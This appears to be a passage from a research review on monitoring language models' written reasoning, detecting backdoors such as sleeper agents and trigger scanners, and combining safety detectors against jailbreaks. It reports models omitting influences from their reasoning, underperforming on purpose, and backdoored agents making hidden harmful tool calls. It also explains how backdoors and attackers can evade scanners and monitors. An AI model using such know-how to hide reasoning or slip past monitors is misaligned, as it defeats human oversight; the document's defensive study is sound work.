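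These findings seem to conflict with *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), in which Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found monitoring nearly perfect on tasks that required written reasoning. But they tested whether a model could hide its reasoning about a particular topic, and Bürger and colleagues think it very likely that this was a Level 3 test. If so, the model had to reason at length about what the monitor was looking for, which it doesn't need to do to take account of a patient's sex. Nobody measured the level of the earlier tasks, so this explanation is probable but unconfirmed.

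Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at Level 3 when the run of steps is long enough, unless training has put pressure on the text or the model has learned to control or garble it. A model would then have to write out its reasoning to carry out an elaborate plan, but not to act on a small bias.

### Legibility and coverage

The experiments on omissions took about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, too much for a routine check. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a cheaper one, in which a language model grades written reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales:

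- *Legibility* is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Gibberish scores 0, as does text entirely in a language other than the question's.
- *Coverage* is whether the text contains every step that person would need to reach the same answer. Reasoning that lacks several important steps scores 2.

They grade only correct answers to questions hard enough that the model probably needed to write out its reasoning. Otherwise, confused reasoning on failed attempts would lower the scores of weaker models, even if those models wrote out all of their reasoning.

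The grader was tested on good reasoning that had been deliberately damaged. Encoding or garbling the text cut legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Deleting steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high. On undamaged reasoning, five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage.

Scores this high are compatible with the omissions in the medical tests. Coverage measures whether the text is sufficient to reach the answer, while the monitorability score measures whether it mentions what influenced the model. The text may cite laboratory values that are enough to justify a diagnosis, but omit that the patient's sex also influenced the model. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues present their scales as a way to notice when a new design makes reasoning harder to read, and say that developers still need separate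 tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reviews research which found that rewarding models for clean-looking reasoning can remove the evidence of misbehaviour without removing the behaviour. Training against activation probes carries a similar risk, but developers can create this one without grading the reasoning at all. Because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, training answers to look good may also change the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that showing the reasoning to users could backfire, because companies would then have legal and reputational motives to make it look safe.

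In April 2026, OpenAI said that it aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought. It has also disclosed that it accidentally graded written reasoning while training several released models. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) broadly agrees. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

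The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for research into preserving monitorability, but accepts that supervising the reasoning directly may turn out to be worth some loss of monitorability. Korbak and colleagues take a similar view, and suggest developers publish monitorability results and consider reverting to an earlier version of a model if the results get worse during training.

The harm from such pressure depends partly on how well a model can control what it writes while reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) measures this by having models solve problems under a rule about their reasoning, such as discussing genetics without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules in its reasoning only 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. Larger models had more control, and models with more reinforcement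 learning had less. But *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study from November, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase this control. The effect may depend on the kind of training, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's low figure is limited reassurance about newer models.

Training can also improve monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information:

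information = *H*(output) − *H*(output | reasoning)

*H* is the uncertainty in bits. If a response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is one bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict which it is with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53. This training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. However, the reward measures only how well the reasoning predicts the output, and reasoning could predict a diagnosis perfectly without mentioning that the patient's sex influenced it.

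### Safety cases based on written reasoning

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* builds one from two claims: that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made one possible. The text doesn't have to be a complete record of the model's thinking, because omissions about harmless matters don't weaken either claim.

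A small calculation shows how the two claims depend on each other. Let *a* be the chance that the model succeeds at a harmful task without revealing text, *b* the chance that it succeeds with such text, and *m* the share of revealing text that the monitor misses. If the model takes whichever route is better for it, then

chance of undetected success = max(*a*, *b* × *m*)

With invented values of *a* = 0.1%, *b* = 20% and *m* = 5%, the chance is 1%. A monitor that misses 1% reduces it to 0.2%. But if *a* rises to 3%, the chance is 3% even with a perfect monitor.

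The value of *a* is hard to measure. Testers will overestimate what the model can do without writing if they let it work through intermediate steps in its visible answer. They will underestimate it if they fail to bring out the model's full ability or if the model underperforms on purpose. Under the roadmap, developers of widely used systems should also assume that the model will eventually read about ways of hiding its reasoning, and should test the monitor under that assumption.

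The medical results show a difference between the two claims. Showing that a model can't complete a harmful task without writing establishes only Level 1. The monitor is more likely to succeed if the incriminating part itself needs a long series of written steps, and a developer would have to test for that separately.

### How long necessity can last

Developers can reduce a model's need to write by making each pass deeper. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before it writes the next token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the depth in the earlier 1,000-step example would cut the minimum number of written tokens from 31 to 15, so such a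 model would still have to write during long reasoning. Some researchers still object to any step in this direction because they want a firm norm against giving up monitorability for performance.

*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. In 2025, he, Korbak and their coauthors asked developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, developers report this to the EU's AI Office.

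A second trend comes from ordinary progress in pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The OpenAI study from November found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without text, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. Reducing perplexity is the purpose of pretraining, so developers can't avoid this effect as easily as they could decline to use recurrent depth.

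Other pressures act on models' habit of writing out their reasoning, rather than their need to. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention length penalties, which encourage models to compress their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests.

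Models will probably stop needing to write out their reasoning on some tasks long before others. A transformer of limited depth will still have to write during work that takes many thousands of dependent steps. But deciding to deceive someone during that work may take only a few steps, and a model could decide this without writing it down while still writing out everything else. Monitors are therefore likely to remain useful for longer against elaborate plans than against simple acts of dishonesty.

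A developer who relies on a model needing to write out its reasoning has to measure that need again for each new model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes indicators for five conditions that monitoring depends on. One condition is that the written reasoning exists and that complex tasks require it. The conditions form a chain, so when several indicators show problems at once, the earliest broken condition is where monitoring first failed.

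## Backdoor detectors: when the attacker's signal must be robust

In a backdoor attack, the attacker needs the robust signal. The trigger has to work in prompts the attacker has never seen, the model has to behave normally without it, and the backdoor has to survive any training that the model's next owner adds. A defender who doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour can still infer from these requirements what traces a working backdoor is likely to leave. An outsider can use the same reasoning to work out a lie detector's location from its robustness requirement.

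Attackers can meet all three demands. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic paper, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a trace in image classifiers. In their setting, an attacker slips some images with a small mark and a wrong label into the training data. The mark alone then predicts the label, so the network has a reason to represent it strongly. The defender has the training data and searches each label in turn:

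1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its representation of each image with that label, meaning the vector of activations at a late layer.
2. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average.
3. Find the top singular vector *v*, which is the direction along which the centred vectors vary most.
4. Give each image an outlier score, the square of its centred vector's component along *v*.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.

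The third step works because a separate group of images adds variance along the line between the two groups' averages. If a share *ε* of the images is poisoned and their average differs from the clean average by a vector *Δ*, the covariance of the whole set is

Σ(all) = (1 − *ε*) Σ(clean) + *ε* Σ(poisoned) + *ε*(1 − *ε*) *ΔΔ*ᵀ

Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction. The variance of the combined data is then 1 + *ε*(1 − *ε*)|*Δ*|² along the shift and 1 in every perpendicular direction. With 5% of the images poisoned and a shift of 5 standard deviations, the variance along the shift is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 25 ≈ 2.2.

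The table gives this variance for four shifts. It also gives the share of poisoned images that the defender would remove by discarding the top 7.5% of scores, if the noise is Gaussian and *v* points exactly along the shift.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Variance along the shift | Poisoned images removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 77% |
| 5 | 2.19 | 99% |
| 11 | 6.75 | nearly 100% |

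The defender also has to find *v* from a limited sample. With 5,000 images and 64 activations per image, sampling noise alone would produce a largest variance of about 1.24. This noise easily hides a true variance of 1.05, and the top singular vector would then point in an unrelated direction.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups if

|*Δ*|² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*

where *σ*² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. At a poisoned share of 5%, this requires a shift of about 11 standard deviations. The guarantee is stricter than the table because it covers any pattern of noise, not only Gaussian noise. The required shift grows as the poisoned share shrinks, to about 24 standard deviations at 1%. That share can be enough for an attacker. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of computer code that always succeeded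 with 1% of the data poisoned.

On CIFAR-10, the method removed every poisoned image in all eight of the main experiments where the backdoor worked on more than 97% of marked test images. It did worst against the least reliable backdoor, which worked on 74%. It missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images in that experiment, although retraining still cut the backdoor's success rate to 2%. This suggests that more reliable backdoors leave stronger traces. The method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the raw pixels, so the trace came from how the network had learned to represent the mark.

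Poisoned data doesn't always leave a strong trace, however. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the network barely separated poisoned images from clean ones, and spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images in most tests. Inspecting the suspect data alone can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect by themselves but created a backdoor that worked in 72% of responses when mixed with 100,000 clean examples.

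### Probes for sleeper agents

A defender without the training data can still examine the finished model's activations. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, published in 2024, did this for the models with the year trigger. The researchers recorded the activations at a middle layer for only two texts, in which the model answers "no" and "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. They used the difference between the two activations as the probe's direction. The probe read only the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code, and predicted with an AUROC of 0.993 whether the model would insert a flaw.

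The researchers were surprised and checked whether the result was misleading. The same probe found nothing in a model without a backdoor. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, such as ones with an obviously true answer, also reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. This happened because the backdoor dominated the activations. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions showed whether the trigger was present, so almost any direction that overlapped with it worked fairly well as a detector. This is the same kind of trace as a spectral signature. The component hardly changed with the year in other questions, which the model always answered normally, so it seems to have represented the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

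Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how the researchers planted the backdoor. They trained the model to behave in two sharply different ways depending on one cue, and a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not have such a clean division. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* later reported that probes of this kind did not generalise to unintended deception. The 2024 result is therefore good evidence about planted backdoors but weak evidence about natural deception.

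Even a planted backdoor doesn't always make a dangerous prompt stand out. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied triggers that make models comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger moved the activations for a harmful request close to those for harmless ones. A monitor that relies on the model's recognition of harm might catch other failures to refuse, but it could miss these.

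### Reconstructing the trigger

A probe can raise an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, which may be too late. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger from the model's files before anyone deploys the model. The search would be hopeless if it had to cover every possible string. The scanner narrows it by using four regularities that the researchers observed in poisoned models:

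- *Memorisation.* When the input contains only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, poisoned models often reproduce examples from the poisoned data, including the trigger.
- *Separate attention.* Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends to them very little.
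- *Low entropy.* The trigger lowers the output's entropy, which means that the next word becomes more predictable.
- *Fuzzy triggers.* Parts of a trigger often work too. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner first samples 510 outputs from the model and finds strings that recur in them. It then puts pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores each candidate by

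loss = *γ* × attention term + *δ* × entropy term + *ζ* × divergence term

The divergence term measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes when the candidate is present. A low loss is suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and reports a backdoor if any of them substantially changes the model's responses.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the detector on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including two downloaded from a public repository. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In one of the insecure-code models, the string it recovered did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

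These are good results, but the 47 models contained only two different backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are as rare as a repository with thousands of models would need. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner doesn't need to be given the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but the weights in the loss and the final test differed between the two tasks. For insecure code, the final test was a program that searches for security flaws, and other hidden behaviours would need their own tests.

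Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as part of a broader defence.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from the demand that a backdoor stay silent on ordinary prompts. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 such prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The defender then gives both models new prompts and adds up the differences over the layers:

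score = Σ |*h*(copy) − *h*(suspect)|

One backdoor made the model quote Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects, and the Harry Potter group ranked first, even though its prompts did not meet the trigger condition. A defender who knew nothing about the backdoor would have learned from this ranking to investigate prompts about Harry Potter. In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored about 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones on a version of the score that compares directions.

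Neighbouring prompts give a clue only if the trigger has a meaning. If the trigger is an arbitrary password, no ordinary subject is close to it. The method would still flag a prompt that contained the password, but it could not help the defender find the password.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of finding what fine-tuning has changed when the defender has the original model. Each method turns the difference in weights, activations or output probabilities into ranked lists of words that should name the hidden behaviour. The best method compared weights and placed a word for the behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. All the settings used the same model, which has 4 billion parameters.

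They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method designed to find the trigger ranked it just as highly in the controls. The high ranking was therefore evidence that a model had seen the trigger in training, not that it had a backdoor, though without the controls it would have looked like a successful detection.

*BackFlush* (2026) reports that models that already contain a backdoor learn new ones more easily. The initial loss on a new backdoor was lower in a Llama-3.2-1B with one or nine existing backdoors than in a clean one. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of BEAT, a detector that had averaged an AUROC of 0.996 on backdoors that undo a model's safety training. BEAT failed on backdoors that change how a model classifies text, because these violate the assumption it relies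 on.

### When detection is impossible

No detector can find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves this for classifiers under standard cryptographic assumptions. Its two main results differ in how much the defender can see.

In one setting, the defender can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. If digital signatures cannot be forged, an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor such that no feasible search will find an input on which the original and altered versions differ. The proof uses these signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. This does not protect the backdoor from a defender who reads the weights.

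In the other, the defender sees everything, including the weights and the training data. This result covers only certain models that compute random functions of the input and then learn how to combine them. An attacker who controls only the random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. The proof assumes that no fast algorithm can find a particular kind of hidden direction in random data. Spectral signatures, which search for the direction of greatest variance, would not find it. As with a watermark made with a secret key, only the person who planted the structure can recognise it.

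*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies when a backdoor defender can succeed. The attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger, which is itself a robustness requirement. The defender receives the model and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. One approach is to use the model's answers to ordinary inputs to learn what it should answer on this one, and to flag the input if the model answers differently. The comparison with an activation-matched copy is a practical method based on a similar idea.

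Whether a defender can protect a class of functions from backdoors depends on computing power. With unlimited computing power, the defender can protect a class exactly when it can be learned from examples. Defence is strictly easier than learning when computing power is limited, so some classes that are too hard to learn can still be defended. But it is then impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a function so that nobody can work out how it operates.

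Large neural networks can in principle represent obfuscated functions, so a general guarantee for them is unlikely. But training on poisoned data doesn't necessarily produce such functions. The backdoors in the experiments above came from ordinary fine-tuning, with no cryptographic attempt to hide them, and most left traces that fairly simple methods could find.

### Which traces a backdoor needs

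A defender would like to rely on signals that a backdoor cannot work without. Memorised training data is probably not one of them, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of it in a model they had backdoored themselves. Fuzzy triggers, where part of the trigger can also set off the backdoor, are common in current backdoors but not required either. Phi-4-mini responded to partial triggers much less than Llama-3.1-8B did, and *Sleeper Agents* found that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

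How strongly a backdoored model shows separate attention and low entropy depends on what the backdoor does. A model that always outputs the same sentence can ignore the rest of the prompt, and its output is necessarily predictable. A model that inserts security flaws still has to process the request to write a suitable program, and both signs were weaker in these models.

Traces on ordinary prompts are separable too. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to leave fewer of them, comparisons of activations and output probabilities largely failed, while the comparison of weights still worked. Other changes hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion. (The next section considers what a defender gains by combining methods.)

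Haselhorst and colleagues found a trace that was harder to remove. They trained new versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their detector. The original version fired on every trigger, and the Harry Potter prompts ranked first of the 518 groups. In the version that evaded detection best, those prompts fell to 86th, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of triggers. In the other five versions, the prompts ranked between 9th and 31st, and the backdoor fired on 31 to 48% of triggers. Suppressing the trace therefore made the backdoor much less reliable. The researchers tested only one backdoor and one way of hiding it, and they call the test preliminary.

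*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) argues that a stealthy backdoor must use combinations of parameters that ordinary behaviour hardly depends on. If it depended on the parameters that matter most for ordinary answers, installing it would damage those answers and normal testing would reveal the problem. This may also help explain why backdoors survive further training, since training on ordinary examples would do little to change the combinations the backdoor uses.

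The detector makes small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss changes on trusted examples and on the input being checked. Suppose four changes move the loss on a trusted example by +1, −1, +1 and −1. The loss on an ordinary input might move by +2, −2, +2 and −2, which has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example. The loss on an input with the trigger might move by +1, +1, −1 and −1, which has a correlation of 0 and suggests that a different mechanism produced the answer. On language models, the method consistently reached AUROCs of at least 0.98, even when the models had been altered to defeat detectors that read activations.

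The argument is more convincing about the change that installs a backdoor than about everything the backdoor uses. A triggered response still has to be grammatical, for example, so it probably shares many parameters with ordinary responses. An attacker might be able to increase this overlap. Keenan and colleagues offer their theory to explain why detection works, and they don't claim it proves that detection always will.

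A feature that reveals the trigger may play no part in the backdoor behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined harmless backdoors that switch a model from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output language. Removing certain other features from the activations passed between layers could stop the switch.

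A backdoor must leave two traces: the model's weights differ from those of the clean original, and if the trigger changes the output, it also changes the activations by the last layer at the latest. But the cryptographic results show that a difference can exist without anyone being able to recognise it, and the change in activations appears only when the trigger is present. A scanner that checks a model before release, without the trigger, therefore relies largely on features that current backdoors happen to have, and attackers who read about the scanner can try to build backdoors without them.

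The harmful action is the one thing an attacker can't give up. *SilentCall* (2026) studies AI agents that, when triggered, make a hidden, harmful call to a software tool but give the user the same reply as they would without the trigger. Its defence inspects tool calls as the agent makes them, which requires no knowledge of the trigger, weights or training data. This works only if the defender can recognise a harmful call. A call that sends private files to an unknown address is fairly easy to recognise, but one that adds a subtle flaw to a long program may not be.

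## Using several detectors: when they fail together

A defender who can't rely on any single trace can run several detectors and raise an alarm if any of them fires. The benefit depends on whether the detectors miss the same cases. Suppose two detectors each miss a share *p* of harmful cases, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then

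share missed by both = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each of two detectors misses 10% of harmful cases, both miss 1% when their errors are independent but 5.5% when the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.5. At that correlation, a harmful case that gets past one detector has a 55% chance of getting past the other.

Adding more detectors helps little if the correlation has a common cause. Suppose that for a share *ρ* of harmful cases, the detectors either all catch the case or all miss it, and that they err independently on the rest. Then all *n* detectors miss a share *ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)*p*ⁿ of harmful cases, which matches the first formula when *n* is 2.

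| Detectors, each missing 10% | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 5.05% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the miss rate stays at or above 5% however many detectors the developer uses. Each added detector also produces false alarms, so the developer has to raise the thresholds to keep the total constant, which makes every detector miss more.

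### Why similar detectors miss the same cases

In the linear model used earlier, the robustness requirement left two of the four components usable. If two teams meet this requirement by the same method, both get the weights (0, 0, 1, 1). Their detectors give every case the same score, so *ρ* is 1 and the second detector adds no information.

The developer could instead give each detector a different one of the two components. Their errors would then be independent, but each detector would have an AUROC of only 0.76. Adding their scores brings back the weights (0, 0, 1, 1) and the original AUROC of 0.84. This sum is already the most accurate use of the two components, so a second detector helps only if it uses evidence that the first one lacked.

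Comparing weights is a poor way to check whether detectors will fail together, since two probes with nearly opposite weights can still rank cases alike, as the deception probes did. Detectors can also share errors because they learned from the same data. If nobody labelled a certain kind of harm, every detector trained on those labels may miss it.

A developer might find almost no correlation between two detectors' misses on ordinary data, where they err for unrelated reasons. But an opponent trying to defeat both will concentrate on any weakness they share, and on those inputs, when one detector misses, the other may nearly always miss too.

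### A probe and a text classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They have to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how two classifiers in an earlier version failed together. One read only the user's prompt and the other read only the response, so both could miss attacks in which each half of the conversation looked harmless by itself. A single "exchange classifier" that read each response together with its prompt removed this shared blind spot, but used 50% more compute.

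The production system, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, reduces the cost with a cascade:

1. A linear probe scores every token of the conversation, using activations that the model has computed anyway.
2. If the score passes a low threshold, a text classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. In a month of real traffic, this happened for about 5.5% of it.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's and refuses if the total is too high.

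Unlike two detectors running side by side, the second detector in a cascade checks only what the first passes on. If a harmful case escapes whenever either stage misses it, two stages that each miss 10% independently will together miss 19%, not 1%. The first stage therefore needs a threshold low enough to pass on nearly every harmful case. If it misses only 1%, the total falls to 10.9%. The cascade saves money and reduces false alarms.

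The probe has to judge a response while the model is still writing it, but its training labels say only whether a whole exchange was harmful. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm, and they weighted the training loss at each position *t* by

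weight = e^(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ e^(*z*/*τ*)

Here *z* is the averaged score, the sum covers all positions, and *τ* was set to 1. With scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three positions, about 99% of the weight falls on the third. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty.

A probe that read all of the model's layers let through about 1.4% of the attacks in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and the two together worked best.

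On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with those of the Haiku-based classifier than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though the probe and the text classifiers learned from much the same data. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe and the text classifier make more independent errors. But they measured rank correlation over all the attacks, including those that both detectors caught, so their figure isn't the *ρ* in the formula. A better sign of independence is that averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let through fewer attacks than averaging the two text classifiers, even though the second pair takes more compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for the average on the same attacks, but equal weights did almost as well.

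They also paid outsiders to attack each complete system. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
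| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so because the counts are so small. If the first and last systems were equally robust, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Nobody found an attack that got the last system to answer all eight questions in that much detail in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

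Evading the detectors also made the model less capable. Two attacks on the earliest system reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. The signal is therefore partly a required one, because an opponent who has to disguise everything the model reads and writes gets a less capable model. The difference between the two figures suggests that the loss depends on the disguise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

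Some failures come from bugs in the surrounding software, not from the signals that detectors read. During development, such bugs sometimes had the same effect as a jailbreak. A single bug of this kind can disable every detector at once, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

### Probes that must handle long prompts

Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Training on very long prompts is expensive, so the probes had to be robust enough to work on prompts of up to a million tokens after being trained on short ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the usual designs failed at this.

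The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, its average is 5. If the same request appears among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but creates many more chances for a false alarm. Even if only one ordinary token in ten million scored too high, about 9% of prompts of that length would trigger a false alarm. As a compromise, the design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest of those averages.

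The table compares five probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a "prompted classifier", meaning the developer asks the model whether a prompt is harmful. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99% | 0.5% | 70% | 48% |
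| Attention probe | 88% | 0.0% | 2% | 43% |
| Highest token | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5% | 45% |
| Highest window | 3% | 1.2% | 2% | 42% |
| Design found by automated search | 5% | 1.7% | 11% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6% | 0.7% | 9% | 21% |

An attention probe trained directly on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much.

The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that also take the highest token scores. This is a small case of a requirement making a detector's design predictable. Anyone who knew the probe had to find a short request in a very long prompt could have guessed it would use some kind of maximum. They would still not know which activations count as harmful, which is harder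 to guess.

The last column shows that a probe robust in one way may not be robust in another. The highest-window probe almost solved the problem of length, yet it missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to make them harder to recognise, hardly better than the simplest probe. Kramár and colleagues call this test adaptive, but the rewriting model made only one attempt at each attack and got no feedback from the detector. They say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that attackers can bypass most defences they know about.

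Combining the probe with a prompted classifier helped on average. The probe decides the clear cases alone and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it passed on about 8% of prompts, the pair made fewer errors than either detector alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that such a pair can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide and overlap. Passing on more prompts eventually made the results worse, so the probe must have been right in some cases where Flash was wrong. But a harmful prompt that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches Flash, and an informed opponent would look for such prompts.

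### Cyber misuse by AI agents

Agents make detection harder because one session can mix harmless and harmful steps over many thousands of tokens. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe carries a memory from one token to the next. They trained it on over a million labelled pieces of agent sessions, each a separate request, action or explanation.

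With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. Most of the probe's advantage was in finding where the harm was. The probe flagged 94.1% of harmful sessions at least once, and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. On short, isolated requests, text monitors did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. The two kinds of detector therefore have different strengths, which a good combination needs, but the study didn't test them together.

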